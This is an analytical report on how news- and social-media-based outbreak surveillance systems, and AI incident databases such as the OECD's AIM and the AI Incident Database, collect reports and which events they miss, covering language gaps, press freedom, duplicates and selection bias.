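As with news articles, many tweets that mention a disease have nothing to do with an outbreak. Yousefinaghani and colleagues labelled about 4,200 of the tweets they collected by hand and judged 61% irrelevant, including tweets about scientific papers and a "bird flu dance". Diaz-Aviles and colleagues cite a fan with "Bieber fever". Jokes can be harder to filter because they may use the name of the disease in its ordinary sense. When a new coronavirus reached Britain in February 2013, one user joked that they wanted SARS back because they were so tired of stories about horse meat.

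A tweet from someone who has read about flu in the paper adds as much to a simple count as a tweet from someone who has flu. Thapen, Simmie and Hankin (2016), in *The early bird catches the term*, tried to separate the two in tweets from England and Wales. They trained a classifier on 4,600 hand-labelled tweets to keep only those in which people reported being ill, and it classified 96.1% of another 920 correctly. This kind of filter is suitable for counting symptoms, but it could discard a nurse's tweet about her ward or a link to a local newspaper, either of which may be more useful for spotting a new outbreak.

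For avian influenza, filtering out irrelevant tweets roughly halved the number of false alarms in the nine countries where it changed the results. Some of the remaining alarms counted as false were correct. Spikes for Ireland and Ghana reflected bird flu cases that Reuters had covered but that were missing from the official reports used as the reference standard.

Reposts inflate the numbers too. About half of the 209,000 avian influenza posts were retweets, which the researchers removed, but this doesn't catch people who repeat a story in their own words. Thapen and colleagues also checked the number of tweets per user, since a few accounts posting very often may be spammers. None of these filters can show whether a rumour is true.

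Many posts also lack a usable location. Thapen and colleagues reported that 1.6% of Twitter users attached coordinates to their tweets, and a study of dengue in Brazil, cited by Charles-Smith and colleagues, found some form of location in only 40% of tweets. In the avian influenza data, 25% of tweets came from users with no location in their profile, and another 7% from users who gave something like "earth" or "everywhere". Even an accurate profile gives the user's location, which may differ from the outbreak's.

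### How far posts depend on the news

Much of what people post about outbreaks comes from the press. The clearest evidence is in *Combining Twitter and Media Reports on Public Health Events in MedISys*, by van der Goot, Tanev and Linge, who added tweets to the Commission's monitor in 2013 to find sources outside the mainstream media. They searched for tweets with wording similar to the main health stories in the news, or tweets about the threat sent from within 300 km of the event, and followed the links in them. They designed their scoring to favour blogs, Facebook pages, photographs and videos, but most links about health events still led to traditional news sites.

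The researchers started from stories already in the news, so they were bound to find many tweets that linked to those stories, and they give no percentages. But in a German study that searched for symptoms and disease names instead, 51% of tweets contained headlines linked to news websites, according to Charles-Smith and colleagues. In Haiti, tweets and HealthMap alerts followed each other more closely than they followed the epidemic. Over the 100 days, they had a correlation of 0.80 with each other, while neither had a correlation above 0.41 with cases. This pattern doesn't prove that Twitter users were copying the news.

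Social media posts add less to a news-based system when users learn about outbreaks from the press. If the press and Twitter each missed 40% of outbreaks independently, together they would miss only 16%, but if Twitter users knew only about outbreaks the press had reported, the two together would still miss 40%. For the same reason, a tweet that links to an article does not confirm it. Anyone who collects AI incidents from X to supplement press reports faces the same problem.

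Still, links can be useful even when they lead to news. In the MedISys work, they turned up newspapers and blogs that the system was not yet monitoring. They can also lead to a local report before the national press picks it up, which may have happened in Germany.

### How ECDC verifies a post

ECDC staff check about 100 accounts on X and 40 on Facebook once or twice a day, according to the agency's undated *Internal Procedure on Manual Monitoring of Social Media for Epidemic Intelligence*. They first discard posts outside the agency's remit, then handle the rest according to who wrote them.

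Posts from official accounts count as validated. These accounts include those of health ministries, public health agencies, universities and other official bodies, and of senior figures such as a president or minister. Posts from journalists, media outlets and independent experts need confirmation from an official source, such as a ministry's website or ECDC's contact in the country concerned. Staff may share an unconfirmed post with colleagues to get help checking it, but they analyse the information only after validation.

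Even for an official post, staff look for another official source to use in later steps, and rely on the post only if they can't find one. They bring signals of a possible threat to Europe to a daily meeting of specialists, and the chair approves what goes into the agency's reports.

The procedure protects ECDC from most rumours, but it makes the agency dependent on official information. If a ministry denies an outbreak or doesn't know about it, a correct post from a local doctor may never be validated. A minister's mistaken post would count as validated straight away, although the search for another source might reveal the error.

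### After Twitter closed its free API

*Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (Hendrix, 2023) reported that Twitter announced on 2 February 2023 that it would end free access to its API a week later. The company introduced a new free tier, but Indicator, a publication about digital investigations, noted that it only let users post tweets, not retrieve them for analysis. By June the old access tiers were gone, according to VOSON Lab (2023), which makes software for collecting social media data.

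Epitweetr depended on those searches. ECDC discontinued it because of changes to X's API terms, according to the user documentation for *episomer*, ECDC's replacement program. Staff can still read selected X accounts by hand, but that is much closer to what ECDC did before 2020 than to searching all public posts for unexpected signals.

Access to Facebook data also narrowed in August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The closure should not affect ECDC's written procedure, under which staff read Facebook accounts directly, but it made large-scale searches harder for others.

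ECDC launched episomer in 2026. It counts posts by topic and place and raises alerts much as epitweetr did, but it collects them from Bluesky, a smaller network whose search API is free. Each request returns up to 100 posts, and Bluesky allows 3,000 requests every five minutes, so volume is unlikely to be a problem. Coverage is less certain, because Bluesky does not state whether its search returns every matching post, and an outbreak can only show up if people who know about it use the network. ECDC designed episomer so that other platforms can be added.

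The episomer documentation refers readers to the 2022 evaluation of epitweetr for details of the method. That study used only tweets, so its figures for false alarms, sensitivity and speed may not hold for Bluesky.

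## Which places did outbreak surveillance miss, and why?

News-based surveillance detects fewer outbreaks in poorer countries, and it can miss events entirely where newspapers are not online or the software does not cover the local language. The other main reasons a place goes unseen are that its people lack internet access, few journalists work there, or the government puts pressure on the press. On a map, a place missed for any of these reasons looks the same as one without outbreaks. The evidence is most direct for newspapers that exist only in print. For the other causes, researchers rely mostly on single cases and comparisons between countries.

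### Flu outbreaks in 24 countries

In the broadest comparison, an influenza study of 24 countries by Ganser and colleagues, HealthMap and EIOS eventually detected most outbreaks but few on time, meaning within two weeks of their start. HealthMap detected no outbreaks on time in 12 countries and EIOS none in 19, although the EIOS data cover only about two years. HealthMap did best in Bulgaria, the United Kingdom and the United States, where it detected two of seven outbreaks on time. EIOS did best in France and Vietnam, detecting one of two outbreaks on time in each.

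The study uses the United States and India to illustrate the differences. HealthMap's results were:

| HealthMap, influenza | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 55% |
| Specificity | 78% | 88% |
| Share of the outbreak still to come at detection | 94% | 50% |
| Weeks classified correctly | 81% | 76% |

India's lower sensitivity may have more to do with the timing of influenza than with the country's press. Influenza has a clear season in the United States but not in India, so outbreaks are harder to detect there from jumps in the number of reports. EIOS had a sensitivity of 50% in both countries. Its specificity was higher in India (95%, against 69% in the United States) because it picked up many signals in the United States outside the 2018 flu season.

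Laboratories in Nigeria, Thailand and Vietnam tested few people and found few positive cases, so the researchers had trouble telling when an outbreak had begun. HealthMap and EIOS were both least accurate in Vietnam, where they classified 44% and 32% of weeks correctly, but the poor laboratory data make it impossible to tell how much of the error came from the systems. Laboratory counts also include only people who sought medical care and got a test. A country with few clinics may therefore have both weak news coverage and a weak reference standard, which would make surveillance systems hardest to evaluate where they could be most useful.

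Influenza is also a hard test for these systems, because a routine flu season isn't very newsworthy. Ganser and colleagues expect them to do better with rarer and more alarming diseases such as Ebola. South Korea's experience gives this some support. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that analysts at the country's disease control agency used EIOS to screen 99,945 articles between June and October 2023 and identified 425 events worldwide. They found eight of these an average of 20 days before WHO listed them.

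That lead is much longer than any in the influenza study, but it applies to only eight events and is measured against the date WHO published a notice rather than the start of the outbreak. WHO doesn't publish a notice for every outbreak it knows about. According to *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*, WHO's criteria include likely public interest and whether a country needs international help, so the notices partly reflect WHO's choices about what to publish.

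### What explained the differences between countries

Ganser and colleagues used regression to look for country characteristics associated with better scores. These included the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines income, education and life expectancy, and the Press Freedom Index, on which a higher number means a less free press. The table gives the main results, rescaled to make them easier to read. The rescaling assumes that the study measured the HDI from 0 to 100, as the size of the coefficients suggests.

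| Difference between countries | Score affected | Estimated change (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDI 10 points higher | HealthMap sensitivity | +17 | +8 to +25 |
| Press Freedom Index 10 points higher (less free) | HealthMap sensitivity | +3 | −1 to +8 |
| English an official language | HealthMap sensitivity | −13 | −31 to +6 |
| English an official language | EIOS timeliness | −21 | −52 to +10 |
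| Latitude 10 degrees higher | EIOS sensitivity | +8 | +2 to +14 |
| Tropical instead of northern temperate | EIOS positive predictive value | +48 | +27 to +69 |

Human development had the clearest link with sensitivity. HealthMap also detected outbreaks earlier in countries with more reports, though the link between the number of reports and its sensitivity was uncertain. Surprisingly, the number of reports did not correlate significantly with either human development or press freedom. The researchers suggest it may depend more on a country's media landscape, which outlets the news aggregators include, and how people use the internet.

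The results for press freedom and English suggest that HealthMap detects more outbreaks where the press is less free and where English is not an official language, the opposite of what most people would expect. But all three intervals include zero, so the evidence for any effect is weak.

The large positive figure for tropical countries also seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that these systems put tropical regions at a disadvantage. Latitude probably explains this, because the same model added 12 points for every 10 degrees of latitude. A northern country 40 degrees farther from the equator would therefore get 48 more points for latitude, which would cancel the 48 points a tropical country gets for being tropical.

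HealthMap collected few reports from 12 of the countries, where, according to the study, it did not filter news in the official language. Four are in Europe (Bulgaria, Germany, Greece and Sweden), three in Latin America (Costa Rica, Ecuador and Uruguay), three in Asia (Iran, Saudi Arabia and Thailand) and two in Africa (Nigeria and South Africa). Bulgaria was nonetheless one of HealthMap's three best countries for timely detection. The regressions did not identify filter language as a cause of the differences, possibly because a missing language reduces the number of reports, which the researchers also considered as a separate factor. The list is also puzzling, because English is an official language in Nigeria and South Africa, and the three Latin American countries speak Spanish, as do Argentina and Mexico, which are not on the list. HealthMap may have set its filters country by country,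 in which case this variable is a poor measure of language.

All these estimates come from 24 countries, and the models explained 14% to 59% of the variation. The researchers could not fit a usable model for timely sensitivity, so the study does not show what makes early detection more likely. Leaving out Nigeria, Thailand and Vietnam barely changed the results.

### Newspapers that are not online

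Online systems can't collect a story that appears only on paper. *Evaluation of Local Media Surveillance for Improved Disease Recognition and Monitoring* (Schwind, Wolking and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of how much these systems miss, in which people read local newspapers in five countries for 16 weeks. The readers worked for PREDICT, an American-funded project that looked for new diseases in wildlife. Each team listed the local print media and chose two to five titles, leaving out any that already fed into Google News or HealthMap.

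The readers recorded cases of disease and "risk events", meaning circumstances that could help a disease spread, such as a bat infestation. They found 87 events, 71 of which did not appear in HealthMap within a month before or after.

| | Bangladesh | Bolivia | Cameroon | Tanzania | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print titles read | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Events the readers found | 28 | 24 | 29 | 6 | 0 |
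| Of these, disease events | 22 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Events absent from HealthMap | 21 | 15 | 29 | 6 | 0 |
| HealthMap total | 27 | 106 | 7 | 6 | 106 |

Some of the 71 missing events were not outbreaks. Of the 87 events, 46 were risk events, which HealthMap was not designed to collect. In Cameroon, 11 of the 29 articles were about wildlife poaching or trafficking. Even if HealthMap missed all 46 risk events, at least 25 of the missing events must have involved actual disease. Those in Tanzania included suspected cases of Ebola and cholera, reported in Swahili newspapers.

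Cameroon helps separate lack of internet access from lack of language coverage. Four of the five Cameroonian newspapers were in French and the other was in English, so language is unlikely to explain why HealthMap had none of the 29 events. All seven HealthMap reports about Cameroon came through ProMED and clustered around the capital, while the newspapers covered more of the country.

In Uganda, the readers found nothing during a period with outbreaks of Ebola, Marburg virus and measles, probably because of which newspapers they read. The team worked in the capital, Kampala, and excluded many national papers because they were also online. That left two newspapers in Luganda and one in Runyakitara. HealthMap's 106 entries were mostly repeated reports about the three outbreaks, so its totals are not directly comparable with the readers' counts of events.

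The study did not check whether the newspaper stories were true. It also left out radio and television because transcripts are hard to get, although several participants thought people often got most of their local health news from those sources. In Tanzania, the newspapers cost only $62.33 for the whole period and took about an hour a week to read. But reports typically took a week or more to appear on HealthMap, so the method was better at filling gaps than at giving early warnings.

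Outbreaks can appear in the news even where few people use the internet. In *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?*, Collier (2010) tested BioCaster, an automated Japanese system, on 18 combinations of disease and country, using ProMED posts as the reference standard. He found no obvious link between a country's internet use and the accuracy of the alerts. With the best-performing method, BioCaster's sensitivity was 100% for influenza in Bangladesh, where 0.3% of people used the internet, but 24% for dengue in Brazil, where 34% did. However, the Bangladesh result is based on only three ProMED posts.

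Collier attributes this to BioCaster's heavy reliance on international news agencies, whose reporters can publish a story online even if few people in the affected country can read it there. But his test could not detect the effect of complete isolation. ProMED also depends on somebody sending in a report, so both systems would probably miss an outbreak that nobody reported online.

### Places where few people post

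Social media surveillance depends more directly on how many people are online. Suppose 1% of a platform's users who fall ill post about their illness. An outbreak of 1,000 cases would produce about four posts in a country where 40% of people use the platform, but only 0.2 on average where 2% do. A program that needs several posts on the same day to raise an alert would almost never raise one in the second country.

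Published comparisons broadly agree with this but give few figures. The review *Social Media as a Tool for Public Health* (Okebalama, Eke and colleagues, 2026) finds that social media signals are sometimes weaker or more variable in low- and middle-income countries, especially where few people use a given platform. It also notes that people talk about illness differently from place to place, so a model built in one country may not work in another.

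Gaps within countries may be just as large. Social media users tend to be younger and more urban than the population, so a minor outbreak in a city can attract more posts than a serious one in a rural area. *The Application of Internet-Based Sources for Public Health Surveillance (Infoveillance)* (Barros, Duggan and Rebholz-Schuhmann, 2020) reviewed 162 studies of internet-based health surveillance and recorded representativeness as a limitation in 76 of them, more often than any other problem.

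Nigeria looks like a counterexample. *Using SNSs for early detection of disease outbreak in developing countries* (Adebisi, Aregbesola and colleagues, 2021) reports 225 tweets with words related to Covid-19 in the week before the country confirmed its first case on 27 February 2020. It presents them as evidence that Twitter can help detect an outbreak early.

The data don't support that conclusion. The first patient arrived from Milan on 25 February, but the tweets start on 20 February, so the earliest ones cannot have been about his case. The coronavirus was already in the news around the world, and 225 tweets was the lowest weekly total in the study's 11 weeks, compared with 6,551 in the week after the announcement. The researchers also collected nothing from before 20 February and report only weekly totals, so they have no baseline that could show a rise.

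The content of the tweets is also unconvincing. The only example the paper quotes from this early period is a lifestyle promotion with a Covid-19 hashtag. The study included only tweets in English, and nearly 98% of them were retweets. The researchers also chose their keywords from terms that trended up to 6 May, including "curfew" and "palliatives", which nobody would have known to search for in February.

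The 2014–15 Ebola epidemic in West Africa may offer better evidence. According to Ganser and colleagues, earlier retrospective studies showed that monitoring Twitter could have produced alerts before official bodies did. If so, low internet use makes a useful signal less likely but not impossible, at least for a disease as frightening as Ebola.

### Too few local reporters

Even where people have internet access, someone has to find out about an outbreak and write about it. HealthMap's reports from Nepal show how much can depend on the domestic press. In *Online surveillance of media health event reporting in Nepal*, Schwind, Norman and colleagues (2017) counted 50 distinct health events in these reports between October 2013 and December 2014. Domestic sources, nearly all newspapers, supplied HealthMap's first report of 44 of the 50. International sources were more likely to repeat events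 already in HealthMap, and more than half of their reports were only about animals, often bird flu.

Without those newspapers, most of the events might never have reached HealthMap. But most of the newspaper reports came from the Central and Eastern regions, which have the highest population density and the best infrastructure, and the researchers think rural events very likely appear less often. They had no independent count of illness in each region, so they could not tell whether more reports reflected better coverage, a larger population or more disease.

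International news agencies only partly compensate for a weak local press. Collier points out that they tend to send reporters to countries with cultural and economic ties to their home country. Rodde and colleagues found that, for avian influenza, news sources report more on outbreaks in their own region. A region with few outlets therefore gets less coverage both from its own press and from elsewhere.

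This may be one reason why African outbreaks of avian influenza received the least coverage in that study. Rodde and colleagues also suggest that some African countries have less capacity to detect outbreaks, and that cholera or haemorrhagic fevers may leave little room in the news for avian influenza. They did not test these explanations against each other. In a preliminary analysis of outbreaks that the news reported before official notification, higher human development was associated with faster reporting of both avian influenza and African swine fever. The researchers consider those data insufficient for firm conclusions.

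None of these studies counted the journalists in a country or region, so the effect of having too few is still mostly inferred. The inference is plausible because Scales and colleagues found large weekend drops in alerts even from a feed dominated by American outlets.

### Languages the software does not cover

HealthMap also covered only part of Nepal's press. It supported 15 languages, but not Nepali. Two newspapers with a large online presence in English, *República* and the *Himalayan Times*, supplied 57 of the 108 distinct reports. HealthMap would have missed stories that ran only in Nepali, even if they were online.

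Collier describes two outbreaks that BioCaster missed or detected late. It did not report a dengue epidemic in the Brazilian state of Ceará between about July and September 2008, perhaps because it could not process Portuguese. It also did not detect the 2009 influenza pandemic in Mexico until 21 April, because it could not process Spanish. Collier later added both languages. He acknowledges that these are anecdotes, but they suggest that a language gap may only delay the detection of an event large enough for the English-language press to cover eventually, while it can hide a regional epidemic entirely.

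Monitoring more languages does not necessarily make a surveillance system better. In *Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems Used in Epidemic Intelligence*, Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues (2014) compared six systems using 86 events from the 2010 bulletins of France's public health institute. They counted how many events each system found before the bulletin appeared, without relying on any of the other five.

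| System | Languages | Human analysts | Events found early and independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPHIN | 9 | Yes | 72% |
| ProMED | 7 | Yes | 71% |
| Argus | 50 | Yes | 70% |
| MedISys | 60 | No | 51% |
| HealthMap | 7 | Partly | 50% |
| BioCaster | 7 | No | 43% |

The three systems with full human moderation scored higher, whether they covered 7 languages or 50. After adjusting for language, region and type of disease, Barboza and colleagues estimated that human moderation raised the score by 53%. English sources supplied 53% of the reports the systems retrieved, Spanish sources 15% and French sources 11%.

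The study did not find lower detection rates for events in Africa or Asia than for those in the Americas, and the rate for Asia was significantly higher. This offers limited reassurance because the French institute relied mainly on this kind of system to find events for its bulletin. The reference standard therefore leaves out outbreaks that all the systems missed, including any reported only in a language that none of them covered. The study could not count these outbreaks, although researchers can sometimes estimate how many events were missed from the overlap between independent lists.

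Language coverage has improved greatly since then. PADI-web searched only in English in 2018 and 2019 but covered 16 languages by 2021. The Europe Media Monitor, which supplies MedISys with news, now collects from about 17,000 websites in around 80 languages, according to *Uneven patterns of cross-border media coverage following natural disasters*. The monitor still misses places without a substantial digital press and languages it does not yet support.

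Adding a language to the software also doesn't guarantee that the search terms will match how people write. Many social media studies still rely on keywords that researchers choose by hand. These may miss expressions used in other languages and cultures, according to *Early Warning of Infectious Disease Outbreaks Using Social Media and Digital Data*, a 2025 review.

### Pressure on the press

A government may prefer that nobody reports an outbreak, for instance because the news could frighten tourists or make officials look incompetent. The best quantitative evidence concerns official case counts rather than news stories. *Infectious Disease Underreporting Is Predicted by Country-Level Preparedness, Politics, and Pathogen Severity* (Meadows, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 112 published estimates of the share of true cases that countries had reported. The underlying studies estimated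 the true number of cases in various ways, such as testing blood samples for antibodies.

Countries whose media favoured the government reported a smaller share of their cases, even after the researchers adjusted for how prepared the country was for epidemics and how deadly the disease was. A country that scored 10 points higher on a 100-point preparedness index also had about 48% higher odds of reporting a case. Most of the data came from well-prepared countries with little media bias, so the estimates are less certain for the places where underreporting is likely to be worst.

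The link between biased media and hidden cases is indirect. Biased media may make it easier for a government to hide cases, or governments that control the media may also conceal their figures. Schwind and colleagues, who organised the newspaper reading in five countries, expected their method to add less where the state controls the media, but they did not test this.

These findings seem to conflict with the influenza study, in which HealthMap's sensitivity was, if anything, slightly higher in countries with a less free press. Seasonal flu is probably a poor test, because few governments have much reason to hide it. The method also can't detect a miss when a government keeps an outbreak out of both the newspapers and the laboratory counts. If a country hid five of its ten outbreaks this way and the surveillance system detected the other five, the system's measured sensitivity would still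 be 100%.

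## How are AI incidents collected from the press, and what gets in?

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) and the AI Incident Database (AIID) both rely mainly on news articles. Software selects the articles for AIM, while people select them for the AIID. Both are more likely to record sudden, surprising harms involving well-known companies than slow or hard-to-trace ones. Nobody knows what share of all AI incidents reaches either collection.

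### How software compiles AIM

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day carry a tag related to AI, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. In the procedure OECD described in 2025, a small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem to involve neither an incident nor a hazard. The larger GPT-4o then checks the rest.

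Next, the models classify each article, and the event takes the majority label. If the summary suggested an incident but two of the three articles describe only a possible harm, the event counts as a hazard. If none of the articles describes an incident or a possible harm, the event is excluded. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets, chosen partly by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.

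To check for duplicates, the software then finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

AIM processes events from one to four days earlier and keeps adding articles to an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Suppose newspapers report that a chatbot's advice put a man in hospital, and his family sues three weeks later. Coverage of the lawsuit could create a second record, and coverage of a verdict two years after that could create a third. Mengesha and colleagues think the four-day window probably has a real effect on AIM's counts, because follow-up articles often appear months or years after an event.

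The OECD does not independently verify the articles. In November 2024 it replaced older machine-learning software with language models, and in 2025 it was still reclassifying the earlier records. Until it finishes, a jump in the numbers around November 2024 may come from the change in software.

Of the 17 newest records on OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in early December 2026, 11 were hazards, including warnings about AI from the head of MI6, Bill Gates and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Three of the six incidents described a general pattern, such as AI-assisted fraud across Brazil. The other three were about particular events: exam cheating in South Korea, copied dress designs in Vietnam and a romance scam in Taiwan. In the Taiwanese case, bank staff and police stepped in before the victim lost any money, so it looks more like a hazard under OECD's definition.

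Two of the hazards, both dated 4 December, were about the same fall in the price of bitcoin to below $50,000 amid fears that AI could break its cryptography. Duplicates can therefore get through even within the four-day window. Seventeen records are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

### How contributors and editors build the AIID

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018. He recalls on its website that he took the idea from aviation and nuclear power, which systematically collect their failures to learn from them. Anyone can submit a report through a web form. Most submissions are news articles, but contributors also send academic papers, legal filings and social media posts.

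Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AIID by spring 2026. Anonymous contributors, whose number is unknown, sent 934 of them, and 123 people who gave their names sent the other 4,932. Named contributors averaged 40 submissions each, but Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most submitters had sent a single report and a handful had sent hundreds. The most active were current or former AIID editors.

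Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they happen to come across. Some search for incidents, using keyword alerts, or language models and Google Translate for news in other languages. Editors then decide whether the article describes an incident, which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats as the foundational question. If it does, they can open a new record or add the article to an existing one, so an article about a resulting lawsuit three weeks later need not create a second incident. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, or about five reports per incident.

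With so few active contributors, one person's research can noticeably change the record. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. At least 15 are about Kosovo, and nearly all of those involve AI-generated or manipulated images and videos of politicians and elections. Atherton, an AIID editor, noticed reports of such videos around the country's election, looked more closely at the local press and then worked backwards in time. He warns readers not to treat the cluster as a measure of how often harm occurred there.

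An incident can also enter the AIID long after it happened. The same batch includes an incident that the AIID dates to February 2023, when Google's earthquake alerts failed to urgently warn millions of people before the Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey.

### Why AIM's count is so much larger

| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,460 incidents |
| Late 2026 | about 19,660 incidents and hazards | incident numbers up to at least 1783 |
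| Who finds the articles | software, from a news feed | contributors and editors |
| Who decides what counts | language models | human editors |

In spring, AIM had ten times as many records as the AI Incident Database (AIID). AIM's records include hazards, which explain part of the difference, but AIM still had more than six times as many incidents. The spring figures come from Mengesha and colleagues, and the latest AIID number comes from a page on the database's website that lists incidents involving developers of large language models.

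Much of the rest comes from the volume of news that software can process. The OECD says in one place that AIM adds about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it adds about 30. AIM has grown by about 5,100 records since spring, which fits the higher figure better. The AIID added fewer than two incidents a day between May and July.

AIM also contains more duplicates and more articles about general trends. In Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm, AIM had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and articles that combined several cases or discussed the problem in general. The AIID, a smaller collection, had 12 matches, six of which were individual cases.

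That example is probably extreme, because a few deaths led to lawsuits and many months of coverage. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined data on all subjects from AIM, the AIID and a third public collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), then screened out AIM's hazards and merged duplicates. Of the 9,001 incidents left, 6,129 came from AIM alone, though some of these may still be general patterns.

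### Six steps from harm to record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The table applies them to 1,000 cases in which a hiring tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. The percentages are invented, and each applies only to the cases that passed the previous step.

| Step | What has to happen | Share that pass | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
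| Detection | Someone notices that the rejection was wrong | 60% | 600 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that the AI tool caused it | 70% | 420 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 80% | 336 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it, such as a journalist | 50% | 168 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 60% | 101 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 90% | 91 |

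The reporting probability is about 9%, even though no step loses more than half of the cases. Most of the loss occurs before an article exists, so a database that captured every published report would still record only 15% of cases. Better software or more contributors can therefore recover only a small share of the missing cases.

Small differences between groups also add up. If every percentage in the table were ten points lower for one group of applicants, perhaps because they had less time and money to pursue a complaint, only 3.4% of their cases would reach the database. The harm to that group would look almost two-thirds smaller than in the table, even with the same number of wrongful rejections.

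An incident that is likely to pass one step is often likely to pass others too. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is easy to notice, obviously involves AI, and leaves a police report and probably an investigation. Mengesha and colleagues give the opposite example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Nobody there can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. They rank which incidents are likely to get in by reasoned judgement, without assigning probabilities to the steps.

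### What journalists and contributors choose

Richards and colleagues argue that the incidents the press covers are likely to be surprising or controversial, and that harms nobody has yet investigated or clearly described are likely to go unreported. They base this on earlier media research because they had no list of unreported incidents to compare with. They also estimate that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press reaches the AIID, almost all of it through English-language articles.

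Large technology companies developed or deployed the AI system in 35% of the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues analysed. This could mean that these companies' products cause more harm, that more people use them, or that journalists pay them more attention. Seven incidents involved police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. A likely reason for this number is that a small team of AIID editors submitted many of the articles.

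The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of how much attention it received, because a single prolific submitter often finds most of them. The researchers heard from one such submitter who stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when time ran out.

AIID editors have tried to supplement press coverage by tagging official responses from the companies involved. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports as responses, but Richards and colleagues judged that 97% did not meet the AIID's own definition. Most recorded other people's reactions or quoted a company's answer to a journalist. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer issued unprompted, so journalists' accounts remain the main evidence for most incidents.

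The subjects in the AIID have changed over time. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, used software to group the AIID's articles by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018, after which robot stories became much rarer. Articles about bias in areas such as policing, education and health care then became more common, followed in 2023 by articles about chatbots and other generative AI. The researchers, then students at George Washington University, suggest that journalists' focus shifted. But they analysed only articles already in the AIID, so the pattern could also reflect a change in what contributors submitted.

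The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limitation in data collection and not to a real decline in incidents. This affects any trend measured from 2022. In TIME, Booth (2026) cited the AIID for a 50% annual rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024. Unless editors had since added the missing reports, part of that rise was a recovery in data collection.

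OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) examines the same kind of change in AIM. It divides the records into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share and others only intermittent attention. A theme's share can shrink even when the number of reports about it grows. If stories about deepfakes rose from 200 to 600 and stories about privacy rose from 100 to 150, privacy's share of the combined total would fall from 33% to 20%.

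The press also sometimes gets its ideas from the database. In February 2026, a Guardian article took up the AIID's earlier analysis of deepfake fraud as a default business model, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). If contributors then submit such articles to the database, what looks like news interest can reflect the database's own emphasis.

### Weekends and dominant stories

Scales and colleagues found that outbreak alerts dip at weekends. No study seems to have tested whether AI incident data show the same dips, or whether a dominant story displaces others in the data.

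Much of the data needed to test for weekend dips and displacement already exists. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to charts of how long incidents take to reach the press, which publications report them and how many reports contributors submit each day. Testing for weekend dips would require the articles' publication dates, because submission dates also depend on when contributors have time. Testing for displacement would mean checking whether fewer articles about other AI incidents appear in weeks when one AI story dominates the news.

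A dominant story may take reporters away from other incidents, but it could also raise the count, because each new angle on it can become another AIM record. Five of the 17 AIM records from early December were about AI's threat to encryption, which was major news that week.

### Do routine failures lose their news value?

A robotaxi blocking an ambulance is likely to make the news the first time it happens, but may not by the fiftieth. If journalists lose interest as a failure becomes common, each incident is less likely to be reported, and a count of reports can level off while harm continues to grow.

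Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe two opposite effects on the AIID in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents. Growing public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. Trout and colleagues suspect that the second effect is much stronger, but they did not measure this.

By their figures, AIID incidents roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while companies' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level. If the probability of an incident being reported had halved over those two years, the true rate would be about 17% of its 2023 level, which is still a large improvement. Familiarity alone would explain the whole decline only if that probability had fallen by more than 90%. However, spending is a rough measure of use, and it leaves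 out use by consumers, who are involved in many AIID incidents.

The OECD notes on AIM's website that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This is weak evidence that incidents have become less newsworthy, because the share would also fall if the press published more about AI companies, products and share prices.

Some repetitive failures still get in. The AIID's additions from May to July 2026 include at least nine incidents in which AI apparently invented or distorted citations in legal documents, years after the first such cases made headlines. Courts may be part of the reason, since a judge who sanctions a lawyer creates a public record that contributors can find without a news story. Failures that leave no such record seem more likely to go unnoticed as they become routine. Testing this would require a count of events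 that is independent of the press, such as mandatory crash reports, to see whether newspapers cover a shrinking share of them.

### How press selection affects a study of company disclosures

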